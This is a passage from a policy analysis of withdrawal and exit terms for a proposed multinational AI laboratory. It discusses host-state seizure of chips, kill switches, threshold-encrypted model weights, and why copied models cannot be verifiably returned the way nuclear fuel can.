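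The other two parties are in the weakest position when the host withdraws under the supreme-interests clause. The host alone judges whether its reasons justify leaving, and the others get only three months' notice, while building a replacement for what they lose takes at least four months. During the notice period they can secure their own copies of the models, move staff and data out of the host's territory, and negotiate to rent the chips after the exit.

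Under the lock-in, the announcement of July 2029 has no legal effect, just as the American letter about the Paris Agreement had none in 2017. The host can first give valid notice on 1 January 2031 and leave a year later. Petropoulos and colleagues give AI chips an average life of four years, so chips installed when the treaty began would be nearly worn out by the time the host could leave with them. A lock-in that runs only once would not protect chips installed in 2031, which would still have years of use left.

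The lock-in also has a serious drawback, because the host remains a member until 2032 and can copy every new model it has a right to receive. A longer exit delay gives the other two members more time to replace the chips and also lets the host take more of the research. The drafters could end a departing member's access to new models on the day it gives notice, but the host would then have little reason to keep its chips running for the others.

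The ITER terms are the strictest on paper. The agreement runs for 35 years, so a host bound by a copy of it could not leave before 2063. It is hard to imagine the United States accepting this. Forethought would put half the computing power in the United States largely to make the project attractive to Washington, whereas the bidders for ITER were competing to be the host. ITER's bar on withdrawal also applies only to one host. The two states with 30 per cent of the chips each could leave after the ten-year lock-in, although losing either would harm the project almost as much as losing the host.

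Under all four sets of terms, the host can switch off or take over its chips on the first day. If it does so while still a member, it breaches the treaty, and the other two can jointly suspend its rights or expel it, normally after three months' warning. Expulsion would give the host the exit it wanted. Exit terms cannot keep the chips running, but they can make the seizure unlawful and give the others a claim for compensation.

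Forethought's proposal tries to solve this problem with technology. The leaders of all the founding members would have switches to shut down the project's data centres in case the United States tried to take them over. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. That would be six of nine founders, or two of three in the three-state laboratory, so the host could not unlock the models alone.

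These measures would make the other two much less dependent on the host, but not entirely independent. Using the switches would immediately remove 40 per cent of the laboratory's capacity, and the host might have disconnected them first. The encryption protects a stored model, but the model has to be unlocked to run, and a host that controls the chips might then be able to capture a usable copy. Forethought recommends the split only "if technically feasible". Its draft treaty also requires two thirds of the votes for any decision on enforcement, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could block formal action against itself.

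### Why a model is harder to return than nuclear fuel

American nuclear agreements let the United States demand the return of reactors and fuel it has supplied in some circumstances, and treaty drafters might want a similar right over AI models. No state has yet had to return a model, so the discussion below is based on reasoning rather than evidence.

If a supplier ships 100 fuel rods to another country and gets 100 back, inspectors can count and weigh them, and the country no longer has them. If a state leaving an AI laboratory deletes 100 copies of a model in front of inspectors, they still cannot tell whether it kept another. The laboratory's own copy would be intact whether or not the state had kept one, so nothing would be missing from the laboratory's records. Inspectors could examine the logs of data leaving each site, which might expose a careless copier, but a clean log would not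 prove that no copy existed.

The nuclear case is less straightforward than this suggests, as North Korea's undeclared plutonium showed. But recovering the fuel a supplier has shipped is at least physically possible, and everyone would know when all of it had been returned.

Chips are more like nuclear material than a copied model is, because governments can locate and track them. A departing member would need thousands of chips to improve its copy of the model much, but far fewer to run it. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. It has roughly 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. The departing member could therefore run its copy for a small number of users without exceeding the draft's limit on unmonitored chips.

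Model weights are more like the design of a uranium centrifuge than like uranium, because a state that leaves the laboratory could keep a copy. Similarly, no supplier could have removed Iran's knowledge of the centrifuge designs it had bought.

A copied model loses value faster than plutonium, which stays usable in weapons for decades. Abecassis and colleagues reported in late 2025 that models anyone could download were three months behind the best closed ones on some measures and more than six months behind on others. If that continued, a departing member's copy would soon be no better than the models available for free. But under a monopoly like the one Hausenloy and colleagues propose, nobody outside would be allowed to train a comparable model, so a stolen copy could remain valuable for years.
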